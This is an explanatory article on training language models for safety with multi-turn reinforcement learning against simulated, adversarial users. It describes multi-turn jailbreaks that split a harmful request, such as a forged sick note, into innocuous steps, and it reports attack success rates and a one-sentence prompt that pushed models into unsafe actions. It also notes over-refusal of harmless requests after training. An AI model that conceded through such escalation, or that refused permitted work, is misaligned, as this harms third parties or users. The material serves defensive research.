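# On-policy multi-turn rollouts with simulated users for safety reinforcement learning

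## How safety training treats a conversation

Developers use safety training to teach language models to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. In most of this training, the model answers a single prompt and that answer is graded. On-policy multi-turn training with simulated users works on whole conversations instead. A second language model plays the user and may insist, rephrase or escalate. The model in training writes every reply itself, a judge scores the conversation, and the score is used to update the model. The technique combines reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own behaviour, with automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for another's failures.

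Suppose someone asks a chatbot to forge a doctor's note to get a week off work, and the chatbot refuses. The same person opens a new conversation and asks what a sick note usually contains. They then ask for a blank template for a clinic's staff handbook, and then for the template filled in with an invented patient so that trainees can see the layout. Finally, they ask for a different name and this week's dates. A helpful assistant might reasonably answer any one of these requests in isolation, but by the fourth reply the chatbot has written the note it refused to write.

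A reader who saw only the last exchange would find little to object to, because the harm comes from the four replies combined. *SafeMT* (2025) describes the same mechanism in models that handle images and text. A dialogue can split a harmful request into innocuous-looking pieces, when a model would typically block the whole request if it arrived all at once. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines whether a reply is unsafe in terms of the conversation before it, and defines a policy's risk as the expected number of unsafe replies over the entire conversation. A policy here is the model in training, treated as a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply.

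Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, measured the gap on 132 harmful goals. They put each goal to a model both as a single request stating the whole aim and as a conversation in which Qwen3-14B played the user. The simulated user followed a plan of about four steps and adapted each message to the previous reply. The harm score rose from 9.85% for single requests to 86.36% for conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76% to 42.42% with Qwen3-4B, and from zero to 14.39% with GPT-5-mini. Guo and colleagues kept only goals that break naturally into at least three stages, so the gap for harmful requests in general may well be smaller.

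Simply persisting with a harmful request can also elicit unsafe replies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had two copies of the same open-weight model talk to each other, one as the assistant and one as a user with a fixed harmful aim, while a safety classifier labelled every message. Across three models and two harmful prompts, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first. The classifier rated the user's messages as milder over time, which suggests that the assistant's earlier concessions led it to keep giving unsafe replies. Two prompts and one automatic classifier are weak evidence for a general rate, and Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of repetition or the assistant's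 earlier replies.

More turns do not always make a model less safe. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often eight models refuse harmful tool-using tasks after a single exchange with how often they end in a refusal when they run the task over many turns. The two rates differ by 0.063 on average, with four models refusing more often in the multi-turn version and four in the single exchange. The comparison is only suggestive, because the prompt format and available tools also changed. A plausible explanation is that the extra turns came from the model working through a task, whereas in the other two experiments they came from a user who was free to pursue an aim.

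Even a small chance of an unsafe reply adds up when a user persists. If a policy that has not yet failed has a probability of at least $p$ of giving an unsafe reply at each turn, the chance of at least one failure in $T$ turns is at least $1-(1-p)^T$. If $p$ is 5%, this bound is 40% over ten turns and 64% over twenty. Li and colleagues prove in *TRACE* that good results on isolated replies cannot rule this out. Two policies can have the same training loss on a stored set of preferred and rejected replies while one never gives an unsafe reply in conversation and the other gives one at every turn.

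This makes the conversation the right unit for measuring safety, but it is less clear that training must also use whole conversations. The method in *TRACE* trains on single requests only, yet across five models and seven multi-turn attacks it lowers the mean attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain a harmful reply) to 28.98%, from 52.81% for previous methods. According to the accompanying theorem, this can work if the training examples cover the harmful intents that turn up in conversations and the model behaves similarly enough in conversations and on single requests. The case for training on live conversations is that a fixed set of examples may not meet these conditions.

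### The conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, its actions, a transition rule that produces the next state, and a reward. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, fit a conversation into this form by taking the transcript so far as the state. At turn $t$ the user writes a message $u_t$. The history $h_t$ is everything the model can read before it answers. It begins as the opening message, $h_1 = u_1$, and each exchange adds the model's reply $a_t$ and the user's next message:

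$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, u_{t+1}).$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, draws an action, which is the reply $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The user supplies the transition by writing the next message, $u_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)$. The conversation ends after $T$ turns, where $T$ is called the horizon. In the doctor's-note conversation, $T$ is 4, $a_2$ is the blank template, and $h_4$ contains both the template and the filled-in sample.

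Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that ordinary single-reply training is the special case $T=1$. When $T$ is larger, a reply both answers the current message and shapes the next one, which they use to argue for judging whole conversations. For example, when a chatbot lacks the information for a good answer, a rater who sees one turn will probably prefer a reply that answers directly over one that asks for details. Only the user's response and the chatbot's next reply show that asking was better. Safety has a similar problem, because explaining what a sick note contains is fine in most conversations but is the first step of a forgery in a few.

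Write $\tau$ for a complete conversation and $R(\tau)$ for its return, the total reward it earns. Training then looks for weights that maximise the average return over the conversations that the policy itself produces. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the standard gradient for this kind of objective, which in the notation above reads

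$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right].$$

To apply this formula, the trainer samples conversations and changes the probability of every reply in each one in proportion to how well that conversation scored. The user's probabilities drop out of the formula because they do not depend on $\theta$. The trainer therefore leaves the user's text out of the loss but keeps it in the history, as *MIMESIS* (2026) does for an agent trained against a frozen simulated user. The policy never learns to write the user's lines, but the user's messages still determine which histories come up in training, and the policy gets no practice on any others.

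The reward comes from a judge, a model or rule that scores replies or whole conversations. The simplest judges attach a label. Llama Guard, the classifier in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, marks each message as safe or unsafe. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, prompt GPT-4.1 with a written rubric and get a score between 0 and 1. The rubric multiplies its criteria together, so a reply has to meet several at once to score above 0. In Hu, Li and colleagues' *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a prompted model gives each reply separate marks for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and a weighted sum combines them into one number. The reward has to account for usefulness because a judge that rewarded safety alone would make refusing everything the best policy. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore mix harmless requests into the defending model's training and reward helpful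 answers to them.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, reports that strong models acting as judges agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn dialogues covering writing, coding, mathematics and similar subjects. MT-Bench has no safety category, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well models judge borderline harmful replies.

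### Who writes which turns

Training methods described as "multi-turn" can differ a lot in where the text of the conversation comes from. The user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the reply being trained can each be stored or newly generated, and four combinations matter in practice.

| Regime | User turns | Earlier replies | Reply in training | What is on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
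| Stored reply | Stored | Stored | Stored | Nothing |
| Fresh last reply | Stored | Stored | Fresh | The last reply |
| Scripted user | Stored | Fresh | Fresh | Every reply |
| Live simulated user | Fresh | Fresh | Fresh | Every reply, and the user's reactions to it |

On-policy text is generated by the current version of the model in training. Training on stored replies uses none. The trainer takes a static transcript, a conversation whose assistant turns someone or something else wrote in advance, and trains the model to make those replies more likely. Hu and colleagues start this way. They have one model play the attacker and another, Gemini-3-Pro, play a well-behaved assistant. They keep the dialogues that pass strict thresholds for safety and helpfulness, then train their own model to imitate the assistant's side.

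Gao and colleagues describe the usual method, which treats everything before the final reply as one long prompt, samples two replies from the policy, and trains on the comparison between them. The policy therefore writes only the final turn. Its replies are on-policy given the history, but the history itself is off-policy because it contains another model's earlier answers. The resulting mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift.

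A scripted user removes that mismatch on the assistant's side. The trainer replays a fixed list of user messages, the policy answers each one, and its own answers go into the history. But the script doesn't adapt to those answers. If the policy declines to write the blank template in the second turn, the third message still asks it to fill the template in. The conversation stops making sense, and the policy trains on replies to messages that ignore what it said earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this arrangement open-loop when an attacking model writes all its messages at once without seeing any replies, and contrast it with closed-loop attacks, where each message responds to the last answer.

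Only a live simulated user adapts its next message to the policy's reply. In the final stage of *SaFeR-Steer*, a model called the Safety Tutor scores the policy's latest reply and writes the next attack in response. If the policy refuses, the tutor can try a different approach, and if the policy partly complies, the tutor can build on that. Li, Shen and colleagues call a task interactive, rather than static, when the model's reply changes what it reads next.

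A rollout is a conversation generated for training by having the policy answer turn after turn. Rollouts with a live user are the most fully on-policy kind available, but they have two limitations. First, the histories come from the current policy and one particular simulated user, so training can be fully on-policy and still prepare the policy poorly for people who behave differently. Second, the rollouts lag slightly behind the policy, because trainers generate a batch with one version of the weights and then update those weights, sometimes several times, before generating the next batch.

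### DPO and GRPO

The regimes determine where the text comes from. The method for turning scores or comparisons into a model update is a separate choice, and most work on multi-turn safety uses one of two.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), learns from pairs. Each training example has a history $h$, a preferred reply $a^+$ and a rejected reply $a^-$, and the loss is

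$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid h)} \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the policy to that copy. Each ratio measures how much more likely the policy has become to give a reply than the frozen copy was. At the start the policy and the copy are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the policy moves probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one, and pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. That makes it a natural fit for stored transcripts, although nothing stops a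 developer from building the pairs out of fresh conversations.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If the policy holds three conversations that start from the same opening message, and the judge gives them returns of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6 and the differences are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, about 0.36, gives advantages of roughly 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40. Training then makes every reply in the first two conversations more likely and every reply in the third less likely, with a cap that removes the incentive to change any word's probability too much in one update. Hu and colleagues use the differences without dividing. With either method, if all the returns in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and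 the policy learns nothing from that group, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note. In safety training, this happens when the simulated user is so weak that the policy refuses it perfectly every time, or so strong that the policy fails every time.

GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's reply probabilities move away from those of the frozen reference copy. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into text that the judge scores unreliably or giving the same stock answer to every prompt. Some recent recipes omit it. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, does so to encourage exploration.

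The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates advantages with a second network about the size of the policy. GRPO replaces that network with the group average, but it needs several attempts per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. These attempts take substantial compute when each one is a conversation with another model.

### From single replies to live conversations

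Training from human feedback developed around single replies. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO then trains the policy to score well on that reward model. DPO shortened the pipeline in 2023 but still compared two answers to the same prompt. A multi-turn conversation could be used in such training, but only as a long prompt with one reply at the end.

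Two papers from 2024 trained models to do well over a whole conversation. Lang and colleagues compared complete dialogues between a teacher and a student, both played by language models, and found that training on those comparisons beat methods that treat each turn separately. Gao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B play the user and generated new conversations with the current policy at every round of training. Their 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 70-billion-parameter one on long dialogues. Both papers aimed to improve planning, such as knowing when to ask a question, rather than safety, and their simulated users were not adversarial.

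Safety researchers adopted the idea in 2025 and gave the simulated user a goal. *MTSA* (2025) alternates between improving a red-team model, which simulates a user trying to draw out unsafe replies, and improving its target, with rewards that account for later turns. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) applies reinforcement learning with a turn-aware, two-part objective to models that read images, and gets better results when the model first learns refusal templates. *MAGIC* (2026) trains attacker and defender against each other with GRPO, but the defender answers only a single attack prompt. *SaFeR-Steer* and the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, both from 2026, combine GRPO with attacks that run over several turns, where each message responds to the last reply.

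## Why conversation histories written by another model mislead training

Training on stored transcripts avoids the compute needed to generate new conversations, so live rollouts need a justification. The main one comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Recordings of a good driver rarely include a car drifting off the road, so a system that learns only from them gets little practice at steering back.

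### How one slip can spoil many turns

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the argument mathematically. Suppose an expert that never misbehaves wrote the assistant's side of the stored conversations. A trainer has the learner answer at various turns of these conversations and finds that it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. For a chatbot, a mistake has to mean a difference from the expert's reply that matters, such as an unsafe answer, because two models almost never word an answer identically.

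Until its first slip, the learner's history resembles the expert's, so $\varepsilon$ is a fair estimate of the chance of a first slip at each turn. After that, the history is unlike anything in the data, and in the worst case every remaining reply is bad. A first slip at turn $t$ of a $T$-turn conversation can therefore spoil $T-t+1$ turns, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bad turns}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

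Ross and colleagues give the bound as $T^2\varepsilon$ because their $\varepsilon$ is an average over turns, and all the mistakes could occur on the first turn. They also cite problems in which mistakes grow as $T^2$, so a low error rate on the expert's histories cannot guarantee a tighter bound.

The bound on bad turns changes if the trainer measures $\varepsilon$ on conversations that the learner itself conducted. Suppose the expert writes every reply in a conversation, and the learner then takes over the replies one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover changes the outcome only if the learner slips at that turn. If the expert can always limit the damage to $k$ bad turns by writing the remaining replies, one handover adds at most $k\varepsilon$ bad turns on average. All $T$ handovers together add at most $kT\varepsilon$, which grows in proportion to the conversation's length.

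In a ten-turn conversation with a 2% chance of a first slip at each turn, a model that always recovers immediately has $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$ bad turns on average. For a model that never recovers, turn $t$ is bad if a slip has happened by then, which has probability $1-0.98^t$. The sum over ten turns is about 1.04 bad turns, close to the bound of $0.02 \times 55 = 1.1$. Over twenty turns, the first average doubles to 0.4, while the second rises to about 3.7. A test on the expert's transcripts would give both models the same score.

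Both models also have the same 18% chance of at least one bad reply in ten turns. The quadratic growth comes from how long a conversation stays bad after it goes wrong. If a single harmful reply does all the damage, this simple version of the argument is much weaker.

The linear bound also depends on three conditions. First, something has to supply the correct action in the learner's own flawed histories. In Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the expert does this by labeling each situation the learner reaches. The trainer adds these labels to a growing dataset and retrains the learner on all of it. Second, the learner must be capable of a low error rate on these histories. Third, $k$ has to be small. If even the expert cannot recover a conversation after a mistake, $k$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

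In safety reinforcement learning, a judge's scores replace the expert's labels. A model can usually recover by refusing at turn five, whatever it wrote at turn four, although it can't take back what the user has already read. But the reward has to distinguish recovery from further compliance. If a judge gives zero to every conversation that contains an unsafe reply, a refusal after the first unsafe reply scores no higher than further compliance, so the reward doesn't encourage recovery. DAgger's guarantee also doesn't automatically carry over to GRPO, because the proof relies on expert labels.

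Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that learning from recordings need not scale badly with length. The quadratic bound treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, whereas they analyse how the learner's error shrinks as recordings accumulate. Their learner uses the same weights at every step and trains with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall then grows only linearly with length. No method that consults the expert during training can improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did not do relatively worse on longer tasks, though the results for language generation were less clear.

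This is a serious objection to treating quadratic growth as a law, but its assumptions don't fully fit chatbots. The main theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one. Language models also vary their replies, and Foster and colleagues prove that when an expert does this, the number of recordings needed can grow quadratically, even with live access to the expert. The case for live conversations therefore depends on how a particular model behaves after its own mistakes, which has to be tested.

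### What is particular to safety

A partly compliant reply that is harmless by itself may still make the next reply worse. In the doctor's-note conversation, the blank template is harmless, but it gives the chatbot a document to fill in.

A hypothetical policy never gives a harmful reply when its history contains no concessions, but it makes a small concession in 2% of turns. After a concession, each later reply has a 30% chance of being harmful. The policy would produce no harmful replies when tested on transcripts in which the assistant always behaved well. About 13% of its live ten-turn conversations would contain at least one. In this example, compounding affects whether a conversation becomes harmful as well as how long it stays harmful.

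Experiments on other tasks also suggest that mistakes carry forward. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the earlier assistant turns of conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning and 36% on coding. On controversial questions, the models abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, compared with 18% when it came from the user. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found drops of 10% to 20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks when the context contained failed attempts, even when a model had correctly checked the earlier work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy at the hundredth turn falls as the share of errors in the history rises, even in larger models,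 so a constant 2% slip rate is a simplification.

Some models resist bad histories much better than others, but a small change to the prompt can remove most of that resistance. *History Anchors* (2026) presents models with 100 scenarios in which the three previous steps were all harmful and asks for the next action. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one 76% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48%. When the experimenters added one sentence asking the models to be consistent with the earlier behaviour, the first four chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time.

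Stored transcripts can fail to prepare a model to recover from its own mistakes. If developers keep only conversations in which the assistant behaved well, as they often do when filtering for quality, the model never trains on a history in which the assistant gave in to a harmful request. If they include bad replies, those usually come from another model or a template. One model may give in when a request is framed as fiction, while another may give in when the user claims a professional need, and practice at recovering from one mistake may not help with the other.

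*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch within a single reply. It trains models that write out their reasoning before answering. A monitoring model finds the point at which the policy's reasoning first becomes unsafe, and the trainer stores the text up to that point. Later rollouts start from these stored beginnings and earn a reward of 1 if the answer is safe and does not refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The store is limited in size and drops its oldest entries, because the policy's typical failures change as it learns. Zhang and colleagues report better robustness than existing methods, especially against unfamiliar attacks. Their comparisons included a method that trains recovery from fixed, externally supplied unsafe beginnings. The approach could plausibly work across the turns of a conversation, but they did not test that.

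Another model's mistakes can still be useful in training. Nam and colleagues trained three small models on histories with randomly chosen wrong answers, and accuracy after misleading earlier turns was 43% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The benefit did not reliably extend to live conversations in which the model made repeated attempts and had to correct its own errors. Inserted mistakes seem to teach a model to disregard bad context, but it also needs to learn to correct itself.

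### A direct test on dialogue

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, apply the argument to conversations and then test it. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that wrote the replies in the stored conversations and $\pi$ the policy in training. At turn $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ now stands for the average distance between their reply probabilities on the stored histories, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they have no reply in common. If the reward for a turn never exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the policies' expected returns $J$ satisfy

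$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi')| \le R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

If the distance is the same at every turn, this is again quadratic in $T$, because a difference at turn $t$ affects the reward at that turn and can change the history at every later turn.

The bound is too loose to predict how much damage to expect. For the seven-round conversations in the experiments, it exceeds the largest possible difference in return once the distance passes 0.5 at every turn. The distance between two models that word their replies differently is probably well above that. The experiments also give a reward only at the end of the conversation, and in that case the same proof gives a bound that grows linearly. The theorem identifies a way training can go wrong, but evidence that it matters has to come from the experiments.

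Wang and colleagues' second theorem has the same form as the first, with $\varepsilon_t$ replaced by $\delta_t$, the distance between what a real user and a simulated user would write next. Live rollouts remove the mismatch in the assistant's replies, but they can introduce one in the user's messages, which can also compound. For example, if the policy proposes a bad edit to a document, a real user would object, but an overly agreeable simulated user accepts it, so the policy gets no practice at handling the objection. In safety training, a simulated attacker that gives up after one refusal would cause a similar problem.

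To fix this, they calibrate the simulator before training the policy. They fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on the user's side of recorded conversations, giving it the task, the correct result and the dialogue so far. They then freeze it and train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model against it with GRPO, using 32 conversations for each prompt. In the mathematics task, the assistant works through a hard problem with a simulated student, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. In the editing task, the simulated user gives vague instructions, and the reward is BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference document. The table gives averages over three runs of 200 test problems each.

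| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Editing BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Stored histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Live, uncalibrated user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Live, calibrated user | 91.5% | 34.6 |

In mathematics, training on live conversations worked better than training on stored histories, even with the uncalibrated user. In editing, training with the uncalibrated user left the policy worse than before. One likely reason is that simulated users can see the correct result, and Wang and colleagues observed uncalibrated ones accepting wrong answers or giving away the right one. Calibration fixed this, but live conversations then beat stored histories in editing by only 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

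The recorded user turns used for calibration came from Qwen3-235B, a larger model instructed to act like a person, although Wang and colleagues describe calibration as matching human behaviour. The same model played the user in the final evaluation, so the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the test user. The results therefore show that a closer match between training and test users helps, but not that the policy would do better with people.

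The stored histories were also unusually favourable. Qwen3-235B played the user, and the same Gemma model, before training, appears to have written the assistant's replies. Policies in the stored-history condition therefore practised with the right user and with replies close to their own, while those in the uncalibrated live condition practised with their own replies but the wrong user. The wrong user did more harm than the slightly wrong replies in editing, but less in mathematics. The experiment did not include histories from a very different assistant, which might have produced a larger gap. Neither task involved harmful requests.

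### When stored histories may be enough

Errors have little room to compound in short conversations. Over $T$ turns, the worst-case bound for a model that never recovers is $(T+1)/2$ times the bound for one that recovers immediately, which is 1.5 times at two turns and 5.5 times at ten. If most harmful exchanges in a product end within two or three messages, a developer may gain more from a wider range of stored conversations than from live ones.

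The shift is also small when the histories come from a recent version of the same model, but it grows as training moves the policy away from that version. To limit this shift, developers can generate new histories periodically, as Gao and colleagues do at each round of training, without generating every conversation live.

A third favourable case is a model that can already ignore its earlier mistakes, as four of the models in *History Anchors* did under neutral instructions. A mistake by such a model affects about one turn, so its error rate on good histories is a reasonable guide to its behaviour in conversation. A developer would have to check this with the instructions the model will receive, because one added sentence changed the results so much.

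*TRACE* trains on single requests and needs no conversation histories, but Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees safer conversations only if the training has a strong enough effect. Suppose an unsafe continuation may be up to twice as likely in a conversation as after the matching single request, and that before training it may also have been up to twice as likely after the request as in the conversation. Training must then cut its probability after the single request by more than a factor of four to guarantee any improvement in the conversation. Success on single prompts is often a poor guide to safety over several turns. Hu and colleagues found that multimodal models aligned on static data lost more than 40% of their safety when tested over several turns instead of one.

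### Letting an expert take over midway

A developer with access to a stronger model can combine the learner's own histories with the stronger model's replies. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, tried this with agents that fix software bugs over dozens of turns. The learner starts the task, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the stronger model takes over and finishes it. The trainer keeps the attempts that pass the software's tests and trains the learner only on the stronger model's turns. This trains the learner to continue from the kinds of situations it tends to create, such as having spent 20 turns looking in the wrong file.

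Lauffer and colleagues first checked that the shift was real by converting the learner's and expert's histories into numerical representations and measuring the distance between them at each turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing, even though the learner had already trained on the expert's behaviour.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the 32-billion-parameter learner initially solved 31.2%. Training on 3,000 complete expert attempts raised this to 36.0%, while training on a mixture of 961 corrections and 961 complete attempts raised it to 39.0% with fewer examples. Later takeovers helped slightly more than early ones, but the earliest and latest groups differed by only eight problems out of 500.

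Training the learner to also imitate its own turns from the corrected attempts lowered the best mixture's score from 40.0% to 31.8%, erasing almost all of the gain. Those turns were useful as context for a good reply but were poor examples to copy. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because it can make a bad reply less likely if that reply receives a low reward.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They randomly choose either the learner or a teacher model to act at each turn, and choose the teacher less often as training proceeds. The teacher also writes its own reply for every turn, and the learner trains on those replies. On 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9% when trained to imitate complete teacher attempts.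 For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%. On histories that the smaller learner produced itself, imitation first brought it closer to the teacher, but the gap later widened again, while the mixed method kept the gap small.

They also found a weakness in relying on the learner's rollouts alone. Training with these rollouts, GRPO used a smaller set of 293 tasks and raised the 4-billion-parameter model only from 11.2% to 11.6%. A weak learner rarely solves a long task, so its attempts give it little to learn from. More attempts succeed early in training when the teacher takes some of the turns.

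The equivalent in safety training would be to let the policy talk to a simulated user until the policy concedes something, and then have a better-behaved model write the remaining assistant turns. Neither team tested this. Software agents have tests that show whether an expert rescued the attempt, but a conversation would need a judge to decide whether the new replies stopped the harm and still answered any legitimate part of the request. The expert would also have to be good at recovering from another model's concessions, which a developer could not take for granted because some leading models are sensitive to their apparent past behaviour.

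## How one training conversation is generated

Training on live conversations needs a program that runs two language models against each other thousands of times with nobody reading along. It starts from a seed, which is either a harmful goal or a harmless task, and generates a group of $K$ conversations about it, each with at most $T$ replies:

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of seeds
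    for each seed:
        repeat K times:
            history = empty
            repeat up to T times:
                message = simulated_user(goal, persona, history with roles swapped)
                if message is the end marker: stop
                add message to history
                reply = policy(history)
                add reply to history and save each token's probability
                if the attack has succeeded: stop           (optional)
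            return = judge(goal, history)
        advantage of each conversation = its return - group average
    update the policy on the tokens it wrote
    every N updates: train the simulated user               (optional)
```

Hu and colleagues made one pass through 2,000 seeds with $K=5$, so their policy trained on about 10,000 conversations. Most details of the loop prevent a specific problem.

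### Harmful and harmless seeds

In the doctor's-note conversation, the seed would contain the goal (a forged note for this week) and a persona, perhaps an office worker who stays polite and always has a plausible reason. *MIMESIS* points out that assistant models playing users behave more alike than real people do, so the persona is there to add variety.

The training set also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a clinic manager who asks for the same template and sample for trainees and then asks for nothing more. The policy can learn from any difference between harmful and harmless conversations that predicts the reward. If every harmful conversation ran for seven turns and every harmless one was a single question, the policy could score well by refusing everything after the third message. Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by rewriting the same original question in a harmless version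 and a version with a disguised harmful aim, then expanding each into several user messages. The simulated user uses these messages as an outline and adapts them to the policy's replies.

Bullwinkel and colleagues make half of each defender batch harmless, but their attacker rewrites only the harmful requests, so a defender could learn to distrust elaborate framing in general. Before training, the defender answered 99.2% of a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. This fell to 95.6% after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 88.8% against a 14-billion-parameter one. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Only the attackers had multi-turn training, so these defenders trained on single exchanges.

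### What each model reads

The simulated user and the judge receive the goal, but the policy receives only the messages. If the goal were in its context, the policy could learn to refuse based on that label, which real users don't supply.

Simulators often write private notes before each message, and these can leak to the agent. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents against a simulator that returns a structured record containing the goal, the agent's progress, the facts the user is still withholding, a tactic for this turn and the message. The program copies only the message into the agent's history.

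The program also swaps the roles in the simulator's copy of the transcript. A chat model normally reads messages labelled "user" and writes those labelled "assistant". To make the simulator play the user, the program labels the policy's replies "user" and the simulator's own earlier messages "assistant". Without the swap, the simulator would likely treat the transcript as an ordinary conversation and write the assistant's next reply.

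For the update, the trainer joins the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens and gives each token a mask value $m_i$, which is 1 if the policy wrote it and 0 otherwise. For a conversation with advantage $A$, the basic loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\,A\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}).$$

The mask sets the terms for the user's tokens to zero, but those tokens still appear in the context $y_{<i}$. Without the mask, rewarding the policy for handling an attack well would also train it to write the attack. Zhao and colleagues also mask raw tool output, because the policy did not write that either.

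Many trainers freeze the simulator so that a change in the average return reflects a change in the policy. This is harder when the simulator is a commercial service, because the provider may update it. Zhao and colleagues used the version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash available before an update on July 31, 2026. When Bullwinkel and colleagues train both the policy and the simulator, they freeze one model while the other learns and switch every ten steps.

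### Stopping rules and length limits

The simplest stopping rule is a cap on turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow three when training their multi-turn attackers. A simulator can also end the conversation by writing a marker once its goal is met, and a judge can end it when an attack succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues also stop as soon as a reply scores above 0.9 for fulfilling the harmful goal.

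Ending the conversation once the attack succeeds saves compute and suits an attacker, which has nothing more to gain. It is less suitable for training the policy, which gets no practice at recovering from a serious failure. To train recovery, a developer has to let the conversation continue and reward a later refusal.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also limit the attacker to 512 tokens in its opening message and 300 in each follow-up, and the defender to 500 per reply. A three-turn conversation can contain at most 2,612 tokens. Hu and colleagues cap the full sequence at 10,240 tokens, which leaves about 1,000 for each exchange in a ten-turn dialogue. These limits keep one long reply from filling the context or delaying the whole batch, but if they are too tight, the judge has to score answers that are cut off.

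### Groups in which every conversation scores the same

GRPO compares conversations from the same seed because the seed's difficulty affects all of them. The comparison is noisier with a simulated user than with a fixed prompt, since the user's messages are also sampled and one conversation may score lower simply because its user attacked more skilfully. This noise averages out over many groups, but the scores within a single group of four or five conversations are only a rough measure of how well the model responded.

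A group whose returns are all equal teaches the policy nothing, because every advantage is zero. If the judge marks each conversation as a pass or a fail, and the policy passes with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

$$p^K + (1-p)^K,$$

as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) explains. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the average number of attempts needed before both outcomes have appeared, which is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$. The table applies both formulas.

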